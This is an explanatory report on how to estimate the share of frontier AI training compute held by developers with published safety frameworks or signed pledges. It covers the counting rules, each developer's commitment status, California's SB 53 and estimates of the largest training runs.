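# Share of frontier AI training compute held by developers with safety commitments

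## What the share measures

The share of frontier training compute held by developers with safety commitments measures how much of the computing power used to train the world's largest artificial intelligence models in a given year ("frontier" models) is held by developers that have made such commitments. Companies train these models on many thousands of specialised chips, which run for weeks or months. Some of these companies have published a safety framework, a document on how they test for and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Others have only signed a voluntary pledge, and some have done neither.

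There seems to be no published estimate of this exact share. The percentages in the later sections are calculated from public inputs: researchers' estimates of how much computing went into particular models and how many chips each company runs, the frameworks, and the lists of signatories. The percentages come with ranges because most of these inputs are themselves estimates.

Interest in the figure comes from the dispute over whether AI companies can govern themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes the company's aim as a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety, and calls for slower progress in capabilities. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a common measure for such pacing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Each company would adopt limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand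 and monitor its models well enough.

A voluntary limit slows frontier AI development if the developers that accept it do nearly all of the frontier training, but if they do only half, the other developers can carry on. The case for voluntary commitments is therefore strongest when a few committed firms hold most of the compute. There is reason to doubt that they do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, and sets out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps.

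Even if the share were 100%, other doubts would remain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, finds that the published frameworks have "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

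### Training compute as a yardstick

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A language model consists of parameters, numerical values that training gradually adjusts as the model predicts the next fragment of text, or token, in a large corpus. By a common rule of thumb, each parameter requires about six operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the adjustment. Training a model with one trillion parameters on fifteen trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation then counts only those. Developers have tended to enlarge the model and the corpus together, so training compute grows faster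 than either.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy one chip of Nvidia's H100 generation for nearly 13,000 years, or 100,000 of them for about 47 days. This assumes that the chips run at 25% of their peak speed, which is about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI models and hardware, assumes 15% to 35% for the main phase of training in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's training of Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Later models may well have taken more, but their developers seldom disclose how much compute they used.

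Chips are easy to count, which is one reason to measure AI development by computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs thousands of chips, often in one big data centre that uses a lot of power. A small number of companies dominate the design and manufacture of the chips. Access to chips is also much easier to restrict than access to data, algorithms or finished models.

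Cost further limits the number of developers. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Very few firms can spend that much, so *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, treats compute as a sign of both a developer's resources and its models' abilities.

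Compute is relevant to safety because it is linked to ability. OpenAI's *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020) reported that a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as a power law with training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same percentage. Some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) show data on 231 language models in which larger training runs also reached lower loss. They also report that the compute behind notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, mainly because developers used more chips.

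The link has weakened since 2020. Erben and colleagues explain that techniques developers apply after the main phase of training, such as reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers), can add particular skills with comparatively little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor because OpenAI concentrated on this later stage with a smaller model.

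Efficiency matters at least as much as the amount of compute. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate for the evaluation group METR that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than having more of it. Two developers with equal compute may therefore have models with quite different capabilities.

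Pachocki favours loss as a measure, and it reflects gains in efficiency that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful, and that laboratories rarely share such data. A simpler problem here is that a share requires a quantity that can be added across companies, as operations and chips can but losses cannot.

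### The formula and a small example

Write c for a developer's compute and s for its status, with s = 1 if the developer has made a commitment and s = 0 if it has not. Then

covered share = Σ (c × s) ÷ Σ c

where both sums run over all the developers in the count. The top line adds up the compute of committed developers, and the bottom line adds up everyone's.

Suppose developer A has 50 units of compute, B has 30 and C has 20, and only A and B have made commitments. The covered share is (50 + 30) ÷ 100, or 80%. The table changes one thing at a time.

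| Change from the starting case | Calculation | Covered share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |
| B withdraws its commitment | 50 ÷ 100 | 50% |
| C makes a commitment | 100 ÷ 100 | 100% |
| C triples its compute, still uncommitted | 80 ÷ 140 | 57% |
| The count adds D, uncommitted, with 25 units | 80 ÷ 125 | 64% |

When a developer changes status, the share moves by that developer's portion of the total, which is 30 percentage points for B and 20 for C. One large company can therefore outweigh several small ones. The share can also fall while every developer keeps its commitments, if C's compute grows faster than A's and B's. An error in any one value of c affects the whole result. If outsiders know only that C has between 10 and 40 units, the share in the starting case could be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

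The formula gives no partial credit, so a detailed framework with outside audits and a thin one without them both get s = 1. The share also doesn't measure absolute amounts of compute, so it can stay constant while the compute held by uncommitted developers grows quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. An uncommitted developer that held a steady 10% of that capacity would have tripled its own computing power over the year.

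### Operations, capacity and ownership

The letter c can stand for several things, and the choice changes the answer.

Training compute can mean the operations, in FLOP, spent on a particular model. The usual figure covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, excludes versions that the developer tried and discarded. Most of the work on a new model falls outside that figure. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai over slightly later periods. For each dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about ten on research compute in total and MiniMax between four and five, so counting only final runs would overstate MiniMax's compute relative to OpenAI's.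 The comparison is shaky, since MiniMax's figure drops to about 12% without one family of video models. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

Capacity is the set of chips that a developer can run on a given date, whether it owns or rents them, so it describes a speed rather than an amount of work done. Because developers use many types of chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. At peak speed, one million H100e would perform 1.7 × 10^26 operations in a day, more than the total needed to train many frontier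 models. In practice, no developer comes near that speed, and much of a developer's fleet isn't used for training. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and development and inference, which is running finished models for users.

Epoch AI's ownership figures credit rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so the compute a developer owns can differ widely from the compute it uses. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and owned very little of it. Google owned roughly five million H100e, but Epoch AI estimates that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million, with a range from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The rest served cloud customers and Google's other products. By Epoch AI's count, the hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that date. In a share based on ownership,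 Anthropic and OpenAI would count for very little, and the result would depend instead on the safety commitments of the cloud companies that rent chips to them.

The estimate from individual training runs is measured in operations. The estimate from what developers use takes capacity as a proxy for training compute, on the assumption that developers devote broadly similar portions of their fleets to training. Ownership figures help identify who could grant or withhold the chips. They are also useful for China, because Epoch AI's figures on use cover only five developers, all American.

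Whichever quantity is measured, the share depends on whose compute the denominator includes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all five had commitments and no other developer did, the covered share would be 100% of the five developers' compute but under 50% of the world's. The world total includes a lot of computing that has little to do with frontier models, such as the systems that choose advertisements, while the five-developer total leaves out every Chinese developer.

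### Three counting rules

The remaining variable, s, is the judgment of whether a developer counts as committed. Reasonable people would disagree about this, so the later calculations use three fixed rules.

The framework rule counts a developer only once it has published a safety framework. The signature rule counts a developer once it has signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 (the Seoul commitments), whose signatories promised to publish a framework. For the period before those existed, it uses the White House commitments of 2023. The broad rule counts a developer once it has published a framework or signed any public safety pledge, including the one that China's AI Industry Alliance organised in December 2024.

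The broad rule never gives a lower share than the other rules, because it admits every company they admit. Either the framework rule or the signature rule can give the higher share, because a company can sign without publishing a framework or publish one without signing. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published a framework, including the French developer Mistral AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Unless they have published one since, each has s = 1 under the signature rule and s = 0 under the framework rule.

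## Which developers count as committed

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained the first of the public pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers before release with the help of outside experts, to protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model) and to help users recognise AI-generated material. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple followed in July 2024. The pledge was not legally binding and did not require a framework. xAI, which Elon Musk announced in July 2023, never signed it.

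Under the signature rule, the White House list counts only until May 2024, when the Seoul commitments replaced it. All seven of the first signatories signed both, so they count as committed without a gap. In the September group, only Cohere and IBM signed the Seoul commitments immediately. Nvidia signed in February 2025, so under a strict reading of the rule it does not count as committed for almost nine months. This hardly affects the share, since Nvidia sells far more computing power than it uses to train its own models.

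The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories. These were the seven companies from the first White House round, Cohere and IBM from the second, and seven others: xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), South Korea's Samsung Electronics and Naver, and Abu Dhabi's G42 and Technology Innovation Institute. The full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), goes well beyond the White House pledge. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, and to publish a framework on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted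 in February 2025.

The text allows signatories to change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. It also limits the commitments to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory whose models are far less capable could argue that it has little to assess.

On 7 February 2025, days before the French summit, the British government added names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024). MLex (2025) identified the new signatories as Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. This brought the total to twenty, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot AI are not among them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before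 the first announcement, but only Zhipu signed then.

### China's industry pledge

Most of the missing Chinese developers signed a domestic pledge in December 2024. China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, organised it. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives the text and the first seventeen signatories: Alibaba, Baidu, Volcano Engine, Megvii, 01.AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Ant Group, 360, SenseTime, MiniMax, Tencent, China Telecom's AI company and China Mobile. (The English translation renders DeepSeek's legal name as "DeepQuest".) Moonshot is not among them. Volcano Engine is ByteDance's cloud business, and the calculations here count the whole group as a signatory.

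The signatories promise to appoint someone responsible for safety, have specialists attack their models before release to find weaknesses, secure data and infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and support safety research. Singer finds much of this similar to the Seoul commitments, with identical wording in places, and thinks that Seoul directly inspired it. He also notes that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company will do if a model crosses one, whereas the Chinese pledge includes only "realistic safety risk baselines". It contains no promise to halt a model or publish a framework. For these reasons, it counts only under the broad rule.

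The alliance's pledge may still have more practical force than its wording suggests. Singer writes that an earlier self-discipline pledge from the same alliance became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

The pledge had a second round in July 2025, and sources disagree about DeepSeek's part in it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the company "conspicuously absent". *Special Edition*, from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, reports that five companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) joined the original seventeen signatories, which included DeepSeek. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) revises the earlier text, adding a promise to cooperate internationally and a warning about misuse in high-risk settings, but it does not list signatories.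 DeepSeek probably did not withdraw anything, and at most did not sign the revision. The broad rule counts it as committed from December 2024 in either case.

In early February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. If Moonshot was one of them, the broad rule should count it from that date. The table below does not count Moonshot, so its entry is one of the less certain ones.

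### The European code and the New Delhi commitments

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice followed in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It lists xAI separately because xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) had reported it would. This report counts xAI as fully committed because the safety chapter is the relevant one here.

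The Commission's list does not include Meta or any Chinese developer. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta refused to sign. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had taken no public position.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of large models whether they sign or not. The code gives them a recognised way to show compliance, and companies that decline must show it by other means, without the legal certainty that signatories have. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the Act. Its refusal does not change its status under any of the three rules, because it signed at Seoul and has a framework. Counting the code's signatories adds no developer important to frontier compute, because every large developer among them had already signed at Seoul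 and the rest are mostly smaller European companies.

Developers made a further pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at the AI summit in India in February 2026. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI among the signatories. According to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the companies agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test models in more languages and cultural settings. Neither promise concerns severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Nolan that dangers such as loss of control were discussed informally at the summit but left out of the official outcome. The calculations here therefore do not count the New Delhi commitments as a safety pledge. Including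 them would add only some Indian firms, such as Sarvam and Soket, whose training runs are small by frontier standards.

### Who has published a framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve are Seoul signatories. The other eight signatories missed the February 2025 deadline they had accepted. Six of them (Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute) had published nothing that METR recognised as a framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a document about AI that runs on its devices.

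The twelve documents differ greatly in strength. Under the scoring in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a company that combined the best practices of all its peers would reach 54%, three times the median.

The Future of Life Institute collected later evidence, up to 3 June 2026, on nine developers, including the companies that matter most. It found published frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none at Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. Meta had by then replaced its first framework with a second, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Anthropic, whose September 2023 policy was the first of its kind, had reached version 3.3 by May 2026 and has since issued version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

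The latest confirmation for the seven remaining companies on METR's list dates from December 2025. Companies tend to revise their frameworks rather than take them down, so the status of these seven has probably not changed. The entries for companies without a framework are a little less certain, because MiniMax or 01.AI could have published a first one in 2026. Oracle, the only hyperscaler without a framework, has signed none of the pledges described above.

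The newer American laboratories are mostly missing from these lists. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI did not sign at Seoul, do not appear on the Commission's page and had no entry in METR's index. Safe Superintelligence presents safety as its whole purpose, but it counts as uncommitted until it publishes thresholds or procedures that outsiders can hold it to.

### A legal duty in California

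Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed on 29 September 2025, has required some developers to publish a framework. The law covers any "frontier developer" that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Affiliates' revenue counts towards that figure, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that affiliates may include major investors. The statute counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so a model can pass the threshold even if its main training phase did not.

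California law requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it on its website, comply with it and review it at least once a year (Morrison Foerster, *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

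At least one model had crossed the law's training compute threshold before Newsom signed the bill. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about five times the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is therefore wrong to state that no current model meets the threshold and that it lies several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That claim is also hard to reconcile with the article's own estimate that five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, since none would if the threshold were that high.

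SB 53 changes what the framework rule measures. Anthropic published its policy voluntarily in 2023, as did Meta in early 2025, so s = 1 was some evidence of their intentions. In 2026 a developer above both thresholds has to publish a framework whether or not it believes in one. The covered share does not distinguish developers that volunteered from those that published because the law required it. The largest American developers will also find it harder to leave the count, since withdrawing a framework would break the law.

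Companies still largely decide what their frameworks contain. The law requires a developer to explain how it sets thresholds but does not set any itself, and a company may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Because a developer must comply with whatever it has written, one that promises more risks more violations and penalties, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework, which the Future of Life Institute cites for its procedures on reporting incidents under Californian and European law, and has continued to revise its own policy alongside it. A company that does this can keep its legal obligations separate from promises it wants to be free to change.

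A start-up that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP but earns less than $500 million and has no large affiliate counts as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it has no duty to publish a framework. For the newer laboratories, a framework would therefore still be mostly voluntary. The definitions may change, because the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update them.

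### Hard cases

xAI raises the question of drafts. It published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the French summit, and a finished one in August. The calculations here use the August date, because a company that labels its document a draft has reserved the right not to follow it. For most developers a difference of six months would be trivial. Here it is not, since xAI released Grok 4 between the two dates. Under the framework rule xAI was still uncommitted at that point, while the signature rule had counted it since May 2024.

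xAI has also been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and SpaceX itself never signed the Seoul commitments. The text has no provision for mergers. It seems reasonable to let a commitment follow the laboratory for as long as the new owner keeps the framework in place, and the Future of Life Institute still found it published in June 2026, four months after the merger. If SpaceX withdrew the document or exempted new Grok models from it, xAI's status under the framework rule should change that day. In California the merger strengthens the obligation. SpaceX's revenue far exceeds $500 million and now counts together with xAI's.

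Inflection AI signed a safety commitment at Seoul but no longer trained frontier models. Microsoft, which signed separately, had hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, two months before Inflection signed.

Z.ai counts as a signatory without a framework, although sources differ. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented. A month later, METR's index listed Z.ai among the companies without one. The Institute's July 2026 edition matches METR's index and recommends that Z.ai publish "a full safety framework". Z.ai answered the Institute's survey for that edition, so it could have pointed to a document if it had one.

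Yet Z.ai does some of what a framework would require. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that Moonshot has curbed the offensive hacking abilities of its Kimi models and that ByteDance has set up a new safety department. A developer that takes such measures may well be safer than one that neglects its framework. But it can drop them at any time without breaking a public promise, and the covered share measures promises. Chinese developers also face state rules on registering and testing their models, so s = 0 does not mean that nobody supervises them.

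Statements by individuals also do not bind their companies. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the open letter of October 2025 that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. A co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun signed a declaration by scientists in Shanghai that July. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, worked with Concordia AI to write a framework with thresholds and red lines, which it published in July 2025. They offered it as a guideline for developers in general, so it would count for a company only if that company adopted it.

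The hard case that matters most is a developer that has weakened its own framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. The Institute traces Anthropic's change to version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026. This arguably breaks the Seoul commitments, in which the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain, whatever their rivals did. The companies can reply that they revised their approach publicly and that the same text allows this.

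All three rules still count the four companies, because each company still has a published framework. The result would be very different if a safety commitment had to include an unconditional promise to stop. METR's December 2025 comparison found conditions for halting development in all four companies' frameworks, but not in xAI's or Amazon's. Now that the four are hedging their promises to stop, hardly any large developer would qualify, and the covered share would be close to zero.

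### The status of each developer

The table applies these decisions. Framework dates are for the first final version, a dash means the developer did not sign or publish, and the last three columns give the value of s in late 2026.

| Developer | White House | Seoul | Other pledges | First framework | Framework rule | Signature rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | May 2024 | EU Code | September 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
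| OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | EU Code | December 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | July 2023 | May 2024 | EU Code | May 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | Refused EU Code | February 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2024 | EU Code | February 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | May 2024 | EU Code | February 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | – | May 2024 | EU Code, safety chapter | August 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
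| Nvidia | September 2023 | February 2025 | – | Early 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cohere | September 2023 | May 2024 | EU Code | February 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Naver | – | May 2024 | – | June 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G42 | – | May 2024 | – | February 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Magic | – | February 2025 | – | July 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral AI | – | May 2024 | EU Code | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | May 2024 | Chinese pledge, December 2024 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
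| MiniMax | – | February 2025 | Chinese pledge, December 2024 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 01.AI | – | February 2025 | Chinese pledge, December 2024 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | Chinese pledge, December 2024 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba | – | – | Chinese pledge, December 2024 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ByteDance | – | – | Chinese pledge, December 2024 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tencent | – | – | Chinese pledge, December 2024 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
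| Baidu, Huawei | – | – | Chinese pledge, December 2024 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Moonshot AI | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

IBM, Samsung, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, which the table omits, have the same values as Mistral.

Magic had a framework for about seven months before it signed the Seoul commitments in February 2025. Since then, every developer in the table with a framework has also been a Seoul signatory, so the framework rule can no longer give a higher share than the signature rule. The two rules differ only on Mistral, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI and the four omitted companies. Moving from the signature rule to the broad rule would probably change the share more, because it adds DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei.

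## Estimating the share from individual training runs

The most direct way to find each developer's compute is to add up the operations in its known training runs. The main public source is Epoch AI's database of 3,731 models, which includes training compute figures for 38% of them. To find the largest models, Epoch AI searches new releases from companies with enough chips, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, an online repository. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) also describes searching for announcements in fifteen languages other than English.

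### How Epoch AI estimates one model

When a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch AI records that number. Otherwise it prefers to count the operations, using the rule of thumb of six per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same data more than once, each pass counts toward the total. The method needs the model's size and the amount of training data, which developers of closed models (those whose weights they keep private) rarely disclose.

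Sometimes more is known about the hardware. The formula is then

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the database's methods, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so at a utilisation of one third, the run would have used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

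When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It uses each curve to find the compute that would produce the score of the developer's model, then takes the median across all the benchmarks. Newer models get better scores from the same compute, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

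Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, which illustrates the method's main weakness. It overestimates how much compute a developer used if that developer trains very efficiently.

Epoch AI combines these methods with other available evidence. For example, it estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, based on comments from Anthropic suggesting that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

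The database grades an estimate as "confident" if there is a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of three of it, "likely" if within a factor of ten and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses slightly different labels (high-precision, low-precision and speculative), and a model's grade can differ between the two. The guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, while the list labels it low-precision.

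### Llama 3.1 405B as an example

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, to try all three methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report. The rule of thumb works particularly well here because the model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token.

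Meta also reported that the run took 30.84 million H100-hours. According to the technical report, Meta used up to 16,000 chips, so the run would have lasted about eleven weeks if all of them had been in use throughout. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that speed, 30.84 million hours would yield 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so the true figure of 3.8 × 10^25 implies an average utilisation of 35%. Meta reported about 40% for the main phase, which would give 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 16% too much. Part of the difference may be time that the chips lost to faults and restarts. Someone who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 30% to 50% utilisation would have estimated 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

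The benchmark method is slightly less accurate. When Epoch AI left the 405B model out of the fit and estimated its training compute from its benchmark scores, the result was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third too low.

Utilisation is easy to forget, and leaving it out can make an estimate far too high. The Frontier Model Forum allows developers to approximate training compute, mainly as an initial check, by multiplying chip-days by peak speed, and its wording mentions no allowance for utilisation. Taken literally, this method would put Llama 3.1 405B at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is nearly three times too high and just above the threshold in California's law.

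### The largest known runs

The calculation covers training runs of at least 10^25 FLOP for models released from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. It stops there because Epoch AI's published estimates for closed models become too sparse after that. Only the largest runs reached 10^25 FLOP in 2023.

Epoch AI lists 33 models above this cut-off and gives a compute figure for 25 of them. The calculation excludes one of these, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, because it was still in training when Epoch AI listed it. It adds Grok 4, which came too late for the list but falls within the window, bringing the total back to 25. The table shows the twelve largest.

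| Model | Developer | Date | Estimate (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Uncertain, from vague company statements |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
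| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| GLM-4-Plus | Z.ai (then Zhipu) | August 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
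| Grok 2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | High-precision |

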